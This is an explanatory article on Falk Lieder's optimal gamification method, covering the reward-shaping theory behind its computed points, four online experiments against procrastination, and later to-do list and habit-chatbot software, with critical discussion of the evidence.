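# Optimal gamification: Falk Lieder's use of computed points against procrastination

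## How the points are computed from long-term value

Optimal gamification is a method for calculating how many points each possible action should earn, so that the action with the best long-run consequences also looks best at the moment of choice. Gamification means using game elements such as points, levels and badges outside games. The cognitive scientist Falk Lieder developed the optimal version with Thomas Griffiths and others, largely as a remedy for procrastination. The points for an action equal the change it makes to the long-term value of the person's situation, so the person loses points for an action that makes the situation worse.

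Computed points address a problem of timing. Writing a report takes effort today and pays off weeks later, while a video is fun immediately. Most people give too much weight to immediate costs and pleasures, which psychologists and economists call present bias, so they put the report off even though they sincerely want it finished. In *Helping people make better decisions using optimal gamification*, the 2016 conference paper that introduced the method, Lieder and Griffiths point to another cause. The number of possible futures grows exponentially with the number of steps a person looks ahead, so people fall back on shortcuts that consider only the next few steps.

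Points could make the report rewarding now, but someone has to decide how many to award. Designers usually go by intuition or a simple rule, which Lieder's papers call heuristic gamification. If every task earns the same number of points, a person does best by clearing trivial items. If points are awarded by the hour, slow work earns more than quick work. Lieder and Griffiths complained that no theory could predict which schemes would help and which would backfire, so they took a theory from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from rewards by trial and error. They called the result a "cognitive prosthesis", meaning software that makes up for a limit of human planning while leaving the person free to choose.

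Lieder and Griffiths applied the idea explicitly to procrastination in a 2017 conference abstract, *Optimal gamification can help people procrastinate less*. The main statement of the idea is "Cognitive prostheses for goal achievement", which Lieder, then at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Tübingen, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2019 with Owen Chen, Paul Krueger and Griffiths. In an interview with *Scientific American*, he blamed people's short-sighted choices on a "misalignment between immediate reward and long-term value".

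### The decision problem and its value function

The method starts from a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of step-by-step choice. An MDP has a set of states s, such as which tasks are finished, and a set of actions a. The transition probability T(s,a,s′) is the chance that action a leads from state s to state s′, and the reward r(s,a,s′) for that move is negative if the move is unpleasant. The starting state follows a probability distribution. Lieder and his co-authors interpret the discount factor γ, which lies between 0 and 1, as the chance that the person can carry on after each step. A γ below 1 allows for events such as a company going bankrupt before a promotion comes through.

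A policy π is a complete plan: it assigns an action to every state. Its value from state s is the total discounted reward a person can expect by following it,

V^π(s) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ],

where E stands for the expected value and r₀, r₁, r₂ are the rewards of successive steps. The value function V*(s) is the highest such total that any policy achieves from s. It satisfies the Bellman equation:

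V*(s) = maxₐ E[ r(s,a,s′) + γV*(s′) ].

This equation implies that somebody who knew V* would never have to plan. They could add each action's immediate reward to the discounted value of the state it leads to, then choose the action with the highest total. A myopic decision maker, who considers only the immediate reward, leaves out only the second term, γV*(s′), which points can add back.

### Which points leave the best choice alone

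In reinforcement learning, a pseudo-reward, written f(s,a,s′), is an artificial reward added to the real ones. Badly chosen pseudo-rewards can change which policy is best. *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides by Klassen (2016), illustrates this with a bicycle on a short track, where every move earns −1 and reaching the goal earns 100. If each move in the right direction earns a bonus of 3, a step forward earns +2 in total and a step back earns −1. Going back and forth then gains a point per round trip indefinitely, so the best policy is never to reach the goal. Klassen quotes a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm in which this happened. A simulated cyclist, rewarded for heading towards the goal and not penalised for heading away, rode in circles around the starting point.

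Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell found the cure in 1999, in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, the paper that Klassen's slides present. Their shaping theorem is this: pseudo-rewards leave the best policies of every MDP unchanged if and only if some function Φ, the potential, assigns a number to each state such that

f(s,a,s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The proof of the "if" half starts from Q*(s,a), the total a person can expect by taking action a in state s and choosing perfectly afterwards. Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides of the Bellman equation for Q* and rearranging gives the Bellman equation of the problem with points, so the solution to that problem is Q*(s,a) − Φ(s). Because Φ(s) depends only on the state, subtracting it changes the value of every action in that state by the same amount and leaves their ranking unchanged.

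For the "only if" half, Ng and his co-authors showed that a scheme of any other form may make a bad policy look best unless the designer assumes more about the problem. A rule of thumb for assigning points can therefore be harmless on one to-do list and harmful on another.

The theorem can also be understood by adding up the points along a route. Each step adds the potential of the new state and subtracts that of the old one, so the potentials of the states in between cancel. In *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) write the discounted total after T steps as γᵀΦ(end) − Φ(start), regardless of the route. A loop therefore earns almost no points. They also trained software agents to cross a grid with a one-way bonus like the one in the bicycle example, which gave points for progress and subtracted none for retreat. In 20 training runs, none of the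 agents learned the task.

That total still contains the potential of the final state, which matters if a process can end in several ways. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with two end states, one with a reward of 0 and the other with a reward of 100. Suppose the potential is 1,000 at the first and 10 at the second. The first then scores 1,000γ and the second 100 + 10γ, so the worthless end state scores higher for any γ above 10/99. Setting the potential to zero wherever the process stops prevents this.

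### Using the value function as the potential

The theorem permits infinitely many potentials, most of them useless to a person in a hurry. Lieder and Griffiths chose Φ = V*, which gives the optimal pseudo-rewards

f(s,a,s′) = γV*(s′) − V*(s).

A myopic person who feels both the real reward and the points picks the action with the highest expected r(s,a,s′) + γV*(s′) − V*(s). The last term is the same for every action available in s, so it cannot affect the choice. The Bellman equation maximises the expected value of the other two terms, so the myopic person follows the best long-run policy.

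People are rarely that myopic; they give the future some weight, but too little. The formula also works for them because, as Klassen's slides mention, setting Φ = V* makes the value of every state in the problem with points exactly zero, provided later choices are optimal. The weight a person gives to a future worth zero doesn't affect their decision, so someone who ignores the future, someone who gives it half weight and a perfect planner all make the same choices.

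Using V* as the potential is circular for a machine that is still learning, because V* is available only after the problem has been solved. *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (2025) rejects the choice for that reason. In Lieder's setting, a computer deliberately solves the problem first so that a person can benefit from the solution.

### An illustration: a report in two tasks

Take a report that consists of two tasks, each costing 5 units of effort, with a bonus of 20 that arrives in a separate last step once both are done. At any time the writer can quit and do something pleasant worth 1. Let γ = 1, so that later rewards count in full. (The numbers are invented for illustration.)

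Working backwards gives a value of 0 at the end, 20 when everything is done but the bonus has not arrived, 15 after one task and 10 at the start. The score in the table is the real reward plus the points.

| State (value) | Action | Real reward | Points | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing done (10) | Work | −5 | 15 − 10 = +5 | 0 |
| Nothing done (10) | Quit | +1 | 0 − 10 = −10 | −9 |
| One task done (15) | Work | −5 | 20 − 15 = +5 | 0 |
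| One task done (15) | Quit | +1 | 0 − 15 = −15 | −14 |
| All done, unpaid (20) | Receive bonus | +20 | 0 − 20 = −20 | 0 |

Without points, a myopic writer compares −5 for working with +1 for quitting, and quits. With points, working gives 0 and quitting gives −9, so the writer works. The points don't change the long-run advantage of finishing over quitting. The totals are 10 and 1 without points, and 0 and −9 with them. The gap is 9 in both cases because both routes collect −10 points overall.

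Without the separate last step, the bonus would arrive together with the second task. That task would then carry 0 − 15 = −15 points, and the app would seem to penalize people for finishing. *Optimal to-do list gamification* (Stojcheski, Felso and Lieder, 2020) includes the same step in its software for real to-do lists, as an extra "goal-achieving" state that the model enters automatically once the last task is complete.

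### Adding a constant

It follows from the Bellman equation that the best action in the table always scores 0 and every other action scores below 0, so a person who always chooses the best action never sees their total rise. A to-do list also normally shows points beside the tasks but not beside giving up. A writer who sees the +5 on the first task but not the −10 on quitting compares 0 for the task with +1 for quitting, and will still quit. Designers therefore add a constant to make the scores positive.

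Lieder and Griffiths justify this with algebra. If the points f come from a potential Φ, then f + b comes from the potential Φ(s) − b/(1−γ), so the theorem still applies. At γ = 1 the formula divides by zero, so the argument does not cover the report. When γ is below 1, the argument still needs care if the process can end, because the potential must be zero at the end and the shifted potential is not. Khabibullaev and Dandekar worked out that raising the potential by c everywhere except at the end changes the points on an ordinary step by −c(1−γ) and those on the final step by −c. A designer who adds b points to each ordinary step must therefore also add a lump sum of b/(1−γ) to the final one, equal to the discounted worth of b points on every step forever. Without the lump sum, continuing becomes more attractive than it should be.

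The constant is harmless if a person's choices do not affect the number of steps, because everyone then collects the same extra points. This was true of the flight-planning game in the 2016 paper, where each round had a one-in-six chance of ending after every flight, whichever route the player took.

Adding the same number of points to every task on a to-do list can reward useless work. Suppose a report consists of two tasks that each score 0, and adding 6 points per task raises each to +6. A task that takes 5 units of effort and achieves nothing would go from −5 to +1. A strictly myopic writer still starts with the report, since +6 is more than +1. But a writer who wants the highest total, or who treats any positive score as a recommendation, also does the useless task, earning 13 points instead of 12 but wasting that effort.

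Stojcheski and colleagues multiply the computed points by 1.1 to break ties in favour of longer tasks, then choose their constant so that the points on the whole list add up to the total value of the goals. For the report alone, this gives a sensible 10 points per task. Applying the same formula by hand to the report plus the useless task gives 8.5 points for each real task and 3 for the useless one. They call the transformation optimality-preserving, which seems too generous for a list that people can stop working through at any time. Their software reduces this problem by filling the day with the most valuable tasks first.

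A safer way to get +6 is to raise the potential by 6 for each completed task that belongs to the report. The useless task then stays at −5, and the 12 extra points are subtracted in the last step, when the bonus arrives.

### Whether people can game the points

The 2019 paper claims that incentives of this kind "cannot be gamed". This is correct within the model, as long as nobody has carelessly added a constant to the points. Undoing a task and redoing it earns nothing, and two routes between the same states earn the same total, so a person who plans perfectly and cares only about points has no way to game them.

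However, the user supplies the model's goal values. Suppose the writer enters 20 for a bonus that is really worth 8. Finishing now truly yields −2 and quitting yields 1, so the writer should quit. But the points still put work at 0 and quitting at −9, so a myopic writer works at a loss. A far-sighted writer still quits, because both routes carry −10 points, making the true totals −12 for finishing and −9 for quitting. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) states this property generally, saying that the ranking of policies is preserved regardless of the potential and "its correctness". This protection doesn't extend to the myopic people the method is meant to help.

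Other parts of the model can be wrong too. Stojcheski and colleagues assume that users always finish a task once they start it. They also represent the value of leisure by an arbitrary small positive number and leave measuring how much people value their free time to future work. The model doesn't represent the need for rest, so it would rank work above leisure even for someone who badly needs a break. Goals also change. In *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Bahrpeyma (2026) states the classical guarantee for a potential that stays fixed. Devlin and Kudenko extend it to changing potentials, but each step must still subtract exactly what the previous one added. An app that revalues the whole list overnight can break this condition without anyone noticing.

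Users can also cheat. The points are defined for moves between actual states of the world, but an app records only which boxes a user has ticked. A user who ticks off an unwritten section gets the 5 points without the 5 units of effort.

Finally, the derivation adds points to real rewards as if both were measured on the same scale. Whether people feel points as rewards is a psychological question that no theorem can settle. In the example, if the writer feels each point at only a fraction k of its nominal value, working at the start feels like −5 + 5k and quitting feels like 1 − 10k, so working feels better only when k is above 0.4. After the first task, the threshold falls to 0.3. A myopic writer who gives points no weight goes back to comparing −5 with +1.

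### When nobody knows the value function

Computing V* exactly requires a perfect model of the situation and of the person's preferences, and Lieder and Griffiths accept that both may be missing. Their answer is to put an approximate value function V̂ into the same formula:

f̂(s,a,s′) = γV̂(s′) − V̂(s).

A simple way to estimate a state's value is to divide its distance from the goal by the greatest possible distance, subtract the result from one, and multiply by the value of the goal. For the writer's report, with distance counted in unfinished tasks, the estimates are 0 at the start, 10 after one task and 20 when both are done. At the start, working then scores −5 + 10 = +5 and quitting scores +1. The writer still chooses to work, but the margin is 4 points instead of the 9 given by the exact points.

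Because f̂ has the potential form, it cannot mislead a perfect planner, provided the end state is valued at zero. It can still mislead a myopic person. Suppose the first task takes 12 units of effort and the second takes 1. Finishing is still worth 7 in total, against 1 for quitting, but the estimate leaves out effort, so the first task scores −2, quitting scores +1, and the writer gives up. Lieder and Griffiths expected approximate points to help people less than exact ones, and their first experiment supported this.

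## What four experiments found

Lieder and his co-authors tested optimal gamification in four online experiments between 2016 and 2019. They recruited American workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid jobs. The first two experiments used a game small enough for a computer to solve exactly, and the last two used a to-do list of essays.

### Experiment 1: a best route with a large loss in it

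In the flight-planning game, the player steers an aeroplane between six cities. Each city offers two flights, each with its profit or loss marked on the map, and each round ends at random. The best route is a loop from Smithsville to Jonesville (+140), on to Williamsville (−30) and Bakersville (−70), and back to Smithsville (−30), for a profit of 10 points per lap. Most unaided players went wrong at Williamsville, where they chose the flight that loses 30 points over the one that loses 70. A player has to look four flights ahead to see why the larger loss is worth taking.

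One group saw the true pay-offs. For the other three groups, the researchers added points to the numbers on the map without telling the players:

- The optimal points came from the exact value function.
- The approximate points came from a rough value function based on each city's distance from Smithsville.
- The heuristic points were a bonus of 50 for any flight that brought the plane closer to Smithsville, with no deduction for flying away again. This breaks the shaping theorem.

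The table gives the numbers that players saw at two of the cities, as Lieder and Griffiths published them. These numbers include a constant that kept the total on each map the same.

| Flight | True pay-off | With optimal points | With approximate points | With heuristic points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jonesville to Williamsville (right) | −30 | +2 | −22 | −51 |
| Jonesville to Clarksville (wrong) | −70 | −5 | −4 | −41 |
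| Williamsville to Bakersville (right) | −70 | +2 | −4 | −41 |
| Williamsville to Brownsville (wrong) | −30 | −12 | −22 | −51 |

The researchers scored everyone by the true pay-offs and analysed 186 of 200 recruits, leaving out people who answered implausibly fast and the lowest-scoring 5% or so of each group. The median player lost 18.75 points per round without points and gained 5.00 with optimal points, compared with about 9 for perfect play. Approximate points reduced the median loss to 5.00. The median loss with heuristic points was 21.25, not significantly different from the result without points (p = 0.47, where p is the chance of a difference at least this large if the points had no effect).

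Optimal points also shortened the median decision time from 1.72 to 1.14 seconds. Heuristic points made people just as fast, at 1.12 seconds, but did not improve their decisions.

The heuristic points failed because they rewarded a bad short cut. From Jonesville, a player can fly through Clarksville to Smithsville, losing 70 points on each flight. The flight back to Jonesville earns 140, so the three-flight lap nets zero. But both losing flights bring the plane closer to Smithsville, so each lap also earns 100 bonus points. The best route earns the same bonus over four flights. With the bonus included, the short cut averages 33.3 points per flight and the best route 27.5.

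Players with heuristic points could not avoid this mistake by planning further ahead, and practice made it more common. Lieder and Griffiths found that these players chose the right flight from Jonesville less often in their last five rounds than in their first five. The approximate points also make the wrong flight from Jonesville look better at first, as the table shows, but players who received them chose the right flight more often with practice, as one would expect from the shaping theorem.

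The comparison put heuristic gamification at a disadvantage, though. These players were trying to earn the points shown on their map, and the short cut was a good way to earn them. The 2019 paper acknowledges that the bonus was slightly too large for the pay-offs. With a bonus of 10, the best route would have earned 7.5 points per flight and the short cut 6.7. The experiment therefore shows that a plausible rule can backfire, but it is little evidence of how often this happens. It also had no game elements, since the researchers changed the pay-offs directly, which an app usually can't do.

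### Experiment 2: showing the points as stars

In Experiment 2 the researchers awarded the points as stars, which had no monetary value but counted towards promotion from trainee pilot to captain. They used the same game but divided its pay-offs by ten and called them dollars. The analysis covered 316 players in four groups. One group had no points, and another had optimal points built into the dollar amounts, as in Experiment 1.

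The remaining two groups saw stars beside the true pay-offs. In the separate display, the stars equalled the optimal points, so players had to add stars and dollars themselves. At Williamsville they saw −$7 with 7.9 stars for the right flight and −$3 with 2.6 stars for the wrong one, for totals of 0.9 and −0.4, respectively. In the integrated display, the stars already included the pay-off, so players saw the same dollar amounts with 0.9 and −0.4 stars.

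Without points, the median player lost $0.73 per round. With integrated stars, the median player gained $0.17, significantly more than without points (p < 0.001) and not significantly less than the $0.42 gained by the group whose pay-offs contained the points. Players with separate stars lost $0.50, which was not significantly better than the result without points (p = 0.83). Perfect play would have earned about $0.90.

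Separate stars had another possible handicap, because some right flights had negative numbers. The best flight in the game, which paid $14, came with −13.1 stars, while the wrong flight from the same city came with −9.8. *Beyond bounded rationality*, Lieder's doctoral thesis (2018), describes a follow-up with 290 players that raised the separate stars until every right flight had a positive number. They still did not help (p = 0.86), whereas integrated stars did (p = 0.01). Lieder concluded that integrated stars work mainly because people don't have to do the addition themselves. The lesson for designers is to show one number that people can act on directly.

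This result, however, is hard to reconcile with the theory's assumption that people feel points as rewards. Suppose each star feels like k dollars to a myopic player at Williamsville. With separate stars, the right flight feels like −7 + 7.9k and the wrong one like −3 + 2.6k, so the player chooses correctly only if k is above about 0.75. Stars that buy nothing may well feel like less than that. The integrated stars were the ones that worked, but with them the right flight feels like −7 + 0.9k and the wrong one like −3 − 0.4k, so a star would have to feel like more than three dollars for the player to choose correctly.

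Players probably read the integrated stars as advice. The instructions had told them they could earn the most by always flying the route with more stars.

### Experiment 3: five essays in ten days

Experiment 3 came closer to ordinary procrastination. In spring 2017, 111 people opened an account on a to-do list website that contained five writing assignments. Those who finished all five within ten days earned $20, and the rest earned only $3 for each hour's worth of work they completed. The researchers had asked other workers to rate 21 tasks. They chose the four that the raters said they would be most likely to postpone, including essays on North Korea's economic policy and the Brexit referendum, and added an easy one about a favourite TV show. The essays were only 50 or 100 words long, and the raters' time estimates for them add up to about an hour and a half. The site also had links to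 YouTube videos, news stories and Tetris to tempt people away from the work, according to Lieder's thesis.

The optimal points came from an MDP that included the effort of each essay, the bonus, and a small chance of forgetting the tasks during a break. Harder essays earned more points. One group saw these values as points and another saw them as virtual dollars. A third group earned the same number of points for every essay, and a fourth had a plain list. The counts in the table were calculated from the published percentages.

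| Display | People | Finished all five | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No points | 29 | 17 | 58.6% |
| Same points for every essay | 28 | 15 | 53.6% |
| Optimal points | 28 | 22 | 78.6% |
| Optimal points shown as dollars | 26 | 24 | 92.3% |

The researchers combined the first two groups, did the same with the last two, and reported a rise from 56.1% to 85.2% (p < 0.001). The psychologist Mike Oaksford of Birkbeck, University of London, who took no part in the research, told *Scientific American* that the difference was "quite impressive".

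Much of that difference comes from the dollar display. The dollars were virtual, but some participants may have taken them for real money or found them more persuasive than points. The researchers found no significant difference between dollars and points (p = 0.16), although a test with groups of 26 and 28 people could easily miss a moderate difference.

The method as usually described awards points, so the more relevant comparison is between the 22 of 28 people who finished with optimal points and the 32 of 57 who finished in the two control groups. The researchers did not publish this comparison, but the counts give a gain of 22 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 3 to 42. The chi-squared test, which the researchers used for their own comparisons, gives p = 0.04. Fisher's exact test, a more cautious choice for small groups, gives 0.06. If one of the 22 had given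 up, the chi-squared result would have been 0.09. Comparing optimal points only with equal points for every essay isolates the effect of computing the points, and the two tests then give 0.05 and 0.09. This evidence for optimal points is suggestive but much weaker than the headline result.

Nearly all of the gain came from getting people to complete a first essay. With optimal gamification, 87.0% did so, compared with 59.6% in the control groups. About 95% of the people who finished one essay finished all five, with or without optimal points. A large reward for the first essay alone might therefore have worked just as well, but no group received one.

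It is less clear that the points made anyone start sooner. Among the people who finished everything, Lieder found no significant effect on when they began, how long they took, how long their breaks were or how often they played Tetris. He warns that these people are a biased sample. Only one of the people who did not finish answered the exit survey, so the experiment can't show how the points affected the motivation of those who gave up.

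The points in this experiment resembled the separate stars that had failed in the flight game, because the effort of writing each essay was not subtracted from them. That may matter less on a to-do list, where people feel the effort directly and don't have to add a second number to the points.

### Experiment 4: a good project and a bad one

All five essays in Experiment 3 served the same worthwhile goal, so awarding points in proportion to an essay's length might have worked just as well. In February 2019 the researchers tested that rule by giving participants a list of ten essays and a week to write them. Five essays formed a project that paid $20, and the other five formed one that paid $1. Other workers estimated that each project would take nearly an hour and a half, and that a fair price would be $11.50 for the first and $10.50 for the second.

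In one group, optimal gamification gave positive points to the essays in the $20 project and negative points to those in the $1 project. A second group earned points based on length, which made the two projects look equally attractive, and a third group had no points. The published percentages imply groups of 45, 43 and 43 people.

Of the participants with optimal points, 11.1% worked on the $1 project, compared with 32.6% of those without points and 41.9% of those with points based on length (p = 0.004 across the three groups). The three groups wrote an average of 0.38, 1.00 and 1.47 essays for that project, respectively. The share of participants who completed the whole $1 project did not differ significantly between the groups.

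The group that avoided the bad project was not clearly more likely to finish the good one. The $20 project was completed by 42.2% of people with optimal points, 34.9% without points and 37.2% with points by length, differences that could easily arise by chance (p = 0.77). The researchers suspect, plausibly, that the longer list discouraged everyone and so made a real effect harder to detect. The gain of 7 percentage points over the list without points has a confidence interval from about −13 to +28, so it is compatible with both the gain in Experiment 3 and no gain. This second test on a to-do list did not confirm that optimal gamification helps people finish worthwhile work.

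Points by length was also an easy rule to beat, because it does not depend on what a project pays. Another simple rule would divide each project's payment equally among its essays, giving $4 per essay for one project and $0.20 for the other. This rule needs no planning algorithm and would have steered people the same way as the computed points, but the experiment did not include it.

### Whether plain advice would do as well

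No group in the four experiments, or in the follow-up in Lieder's thesis, received a recommendation without points. Lieder and his co-authors argue that telling people what to do would probably undermine their motivation, but they did not compare that approach with their own.

The omission matters most for Experiments 2 and 4. Participants were told to follow the integrated stars, and a negative number beside an essay that pays almost nothing is close to a label reading "skip this". In both cases the software computed the best choice and showed it to people, and it is unclear whether the points had any effect beyond conveying that information.

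Any effect of the points in Experiment 3 is harder to explain as advice. Participants knew that they needed all five essays to earn the bonus, so the points could give them little guidance about what to do. If the points helped, they probably did so by making the work feel more rewarding or the progress more visible. But the evidence for points, as opposed to dollars, is borderline in this experiment. A group that saw "do this next" beside one essay, but no points, would have helped to separate the two explanations.

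### How far the results can be trusted

Mechanical Turk requires clients to approve completed jobs, and the researchers admitted only workers with an approval rate of at least 95%. These workers reliably finish small online tasks for money, which makes them unusual participants for research on procrastination. The experimenters also set the goals and stated their value in dollars, so participants avoided a major difficulty of real to-do lists, where users have to estimate what their own goals are worth.

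In Experiments 3 and 4, the researchers assigned people to groups in rotation as they registered. This is nearly as good as random assignment if nobody can choose their place in the queue. The researchers knew which group each person was in when they collected and analysed the data. Because a website checked the word counts, this left little room for bias in recording who finished, but more in deciding what to analyse. To their credit, their main analysis of Experiment 3 included everyone who had opened an account, even people who never wrote a word.

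The published accounts contain small discrepancies. Lieder and Griffiths reported recruiting 250 people for Experiment 1, while the 2019 paper gives 200. For Experiment 3, Lieder's thesis counts 40 people who did not finish, but the completion rates imply 33. In Experiment 4, the reported completion rate for the $1 project in the optimal group is 10.0%, which is impossible because it would be 4.5 of 45 people. Such discrepancies would be minor in a large study, but in Experiment 3 one person can move the p-value for the effect of points across the usual threshold of 0.05. Anyone could check the figures against the public data.

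The researchers ran each of the four experiments once. Experiment 2 and its follow-up reproduced the benefit in the flight game, but the researchers did not repeat Experiment 3, which they described as relatively expensive and time-consuming. As of December 2026, no independent team appears to have published a replication or re-analysis of any of the four.

Other procrastination research gives some reason to want these experiments replicated. *Replication of “Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance”* repeated a study by Ariely and Wertenbroch, who had found that evenly spaced deadlines reduced procrastination. This time, among adults enrolled at a large American public university, changing the deadlines had a negligible effect. In *Gamification Box* (2026), a different system of automated, personalised rewards helped people enjoy dull tasks more but did not improve their performance on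 them in the short term.

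## From the laboratory to to-do lists and habits

The longest to-do list in Lieder's experiments had ten essays. Each essay is either finished or not, so the list has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible states, and a computer can easily work out the value of each. Each additional task doubles the number of states, so a list of 16 tasks has 65,536 and a list of 60 has more than 10¹⁸. Between 2020 and 2022, Lieder's group in Tübingen therefore looked for shortcuts that would make optimal gamification usable on real lists.

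### One goal at a time

Stojcheski and colleagues model the list as a semi-Markov decision process, which is an MDP whose actions take different lengths of time. The user enters a value and a deadline for each goal, estimates how long each task will take, and states how many hours they want to work. The software then proceeds as follows:

1. It separates the goals from their tasks. Ten goals with ten tasks each would have 2¹⁰⁰ states as a single list, or about 10³⁰. As one problem about goals and ten about tasks, they have 11 × 2¹⁰ = 11,264.
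2. It sorts the tasks within each goal by deadline.
3. It multiplies the time estimates by 1.39, because people tend to underestimate how long things take. The factor comes from a 1967 study of project planning by King and Wilson, and the group adopted it for want of a better figure.
4. It computes values. Every unit of working time has a cost, and finishing a goal earns the goal's value, reduced in proportion to how late its tasks are. The software tries the goals in every possible order.
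5. It turns the values into points.
6. It fills the day with the tasks that the user has assigned to it and the most valuable of the others.

Sorting by deadline saves a great deal of computation. If a goal's tasks have no deadlines, their order makes no difference. Tasks of one, two and three hours take six hours in any order, and the reward arrives after the sixth. If the tasks have deadlines, doing them in order of deadline will meet all the deadlines whenever that is possible.

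Stojcheski and colleagues also claim that this order minimises the total penalty for lateness, but this is wrong when the deadlines can't all be met. Suppose a ten-hour task is due at hour 5 and a one-hour task at hour 6. Doing the task with the earlier deadline first makes both tasks five hours late, ten hours in total. Doing the short task first makes only the long one late, by six hours.

Treating goals one at a time causes another kind of error, which the group illustrates with two goals worth 500 each. The first goal has a task that takes 1 unit of time and is due at time 1, and a 3-unit task due at time 6. The second has a 2-unit task due at time 3 and a 4-unit task due at time 10. Alternating between the goals meets all four deadlines, but software that finishes one goal before starting the other must miss at least one deadline.

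The group expects such errors to be small because the software recalculates the points after every task, but recalculating doesn't help here. After the first task, the software would compare finishing the first goal, which would make one of the second goal's tasks 3 units late, with switching to the second goal, which would make one of the first goal's tasks 4 units late. It would stay with the first goal and miss the deadline.

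In exchange, the method is much faster. Backward induction, an older exact method, took about 193 seconds to solve a list of 16 tasks. The new method solved 800 tasks, spread over ten lists, in about 191 seconds. Both tests used a single possible duration for each task, which removed the uncertainty about time that the model was meant to include.

Users were to use the method through CompliceX, a research version of a productivity app. CompliceX sent the user's to-do list to a rented web server, which returned the day's tasks with their points. The server cut off any request after 30 seconds. Within that limit, the software could handle eight goals with 100 tasks each if every task had one possible duration, but at most six goals with ten tasks each if every task had two possible durations.

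### What 686 points mean

Stojcheski and colleagues demonstrate the software on the to-do list of a student who wants to work for ten hours and has three goals: a machine learning course worth 1,000, a seminar worth 500 and a master's degree worth 5,000. The last column below is calculated from the published times and points.

| Task for the day | Time, after stretching | Points | Points per hour |
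|---|---|---|---|
| Solve exercises | 4 h 11 min | 686 | 164 |
| Write up the solutions | 1 h 24 min | 684 | 489 |
| Read a paper for the seminar | 2 h 47 min | 683 | 245 |
| Read the exam regulations | 1 h 24 min | 619 | 442 |

A gap of 2 points in 686 is unlikely to persuade anyone to choose a four-hour task over a short one. A student who wants points quickly would write up the solutions before working them out, since that earns three times as many points per hour. The 2020 software could not record that one task must precede another. In this example, the student had already assigned all four tasks to that day, and together they nearly filled it, so the software did not choose what to work on.

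The gaps are small because a task's score is 1.1 times the gain in long-term value, minus the effort, plus a constant. For any task on the best plan, the gain equals the effort, so the score is the constant plus a tenth of the effort. The exercises take 167 minutes longer than the write-up but score only 2 points more, which suggests that about 3 of their points come from the effort term and the other 683 from the constant.

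In practice, this is very close to awarding the same number of points for every task, which was a control in the first essay experiment. The large constant may encourage a student to start working, but any other large number might do the same. It also breaks the rule about added constants, because no points are deducted at the end.

The formula also counts effort twice, because the score subtracts a task's effort and the user then feels that effort as well. Stojcheski and colleagues consider this harmless because it amounts to doubling the real rewards. That is true for a perfect planner, but a myopic worker would need the gain in long-term value doubled too. Suppose a useful task takes 10 units of effort and raises the long-term value by 11, while a useless one takes 1 unit and achieves nothing. Leaving out the constant, the scores are +1 and −1. With the felt effort included, the totals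 are −9 and −2, so the useless task looks better. The points therefore work as advice for someone who picks the task with the highest score, but not as the reward that the theory describes.

### Nested goals and impossible deadlines

The 2020 method assumed that users could finish everything on time and computed poor incentives when they could not. Consul, Stojcheski and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal To-Do List Gamification for Long Term Planning*, removed that assumption and allowed goals to contain subgoals at any number of levels. Users can mark a subgoal as essential, rate its importance and give it a value of its own. They can also fix the order of tasks by making the earlier one an essential part of the later one.

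The software solves the top level first, treating each goal as a single task. It then passes the goals' values down to their subgoals and repeats the process until it reaches the individual tasks. "Slacking off" is always one of the options, so the software can recommend dropping a goal.

One of the group's examples includes a goal worth 5,000 that needs 505 units of time but is due in 50. Once the two feasible goals are complete, the best remaining task scores 7.0 and slacking off scores 10.11, so the advice is to stop. This can help people avoid spending time on a project that has a high nominal value but can't be finished by its deadline.

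The points in this example separate the goals much more clearly than those on the student's list. At the start, the best task under the most urgent goal is worth about 1,574 points, compared with 283 for the best task under the next goal and 7 for the best under the impossible one. Tasks within a subgoal still differ only slightly, such as 1,574.467 points against 1,574.308.

Other gaps are misleading. The most urgent goal has two essential subgoals, but tasks in one start at 1,574 points, while tasks in the other start at 323 and rise to 940 once the first subgoal is complete. A user could easily conclude that the second subgoal matters less. The totals are also hard to interpret because following the recommended order earns about 13,440 points for goals and tasks that the user valued at 1,770.

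Consul and colleagues tested the method on 28 lists they designed, using a simulated worker that always chose the highest-scoring task and finished exactly on time. On every list, the worker earned as much with the approximate points as with exact ones. The software also solved a list of 576 tasks under nine goals within the 30-second limit, although the tasks were all equally long and important. *Leveraging AI for Effective To-Do List Gamification*, a workshop paper by Consul, Stojcheski and Lieder (2022), presented the method to app designers and offered it as a free web service.

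All of these tests evaluated the algorithm. Nobody used the points to get through a to-do list, so the tests provide no evidence that the points reduce procrastination.

### The Good Habit Bot

A habit is much easier to model than a to-do list, because the person faces the same choice every day. In 2021 Lieder's group tested a chatbot that helps people form a habit of drinking water at a chosen moment, such as the first bite of lunch. *Gamification of Behavior Change* (Lieder, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes the model and the trial.

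The state is the strength of the habit, s, between 0 and 1. Success raises it to s + 0.1(1 − s), and a lapse lowers it to 0.9s. Drinking the water takes effort equal to 1 − s, so it becomes easier as the habit grows. When s passes 0.9, the habit counts as established and its health benefits arrive.

Under these assumptions, each success increases the long-term value by 1 − s, which equals the effort it took. The bot multiplies this by 13, the most points it can award, and rounds the result. A person who drank the water on two of the past seven days starts at s = 2/7. Succeeding on the first day earns them round(13 × 5/7) = 9 points and raises the strength to about 0.36. With a lapse, they would lose 4 points and the strength would fall to about 0.26.

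Because the points follow the shaping theorem, someone who drinks the water every other day stops gaining points overall once the habit's strength settles at around one half. At that strength, they earn 7 points for each success and lose 7 for each lapse.

The trial lasted 40 days, including 21 days of daily questions from the bot and a follow-up period. Participants came from Prolific, an online platform for recruiting research volunteers. Each chose a moment for drinking and reported daily whether they had done so. One group also received reminders, encouraging messages and points. A second received the reminders and messages without points, and a third received none of these.

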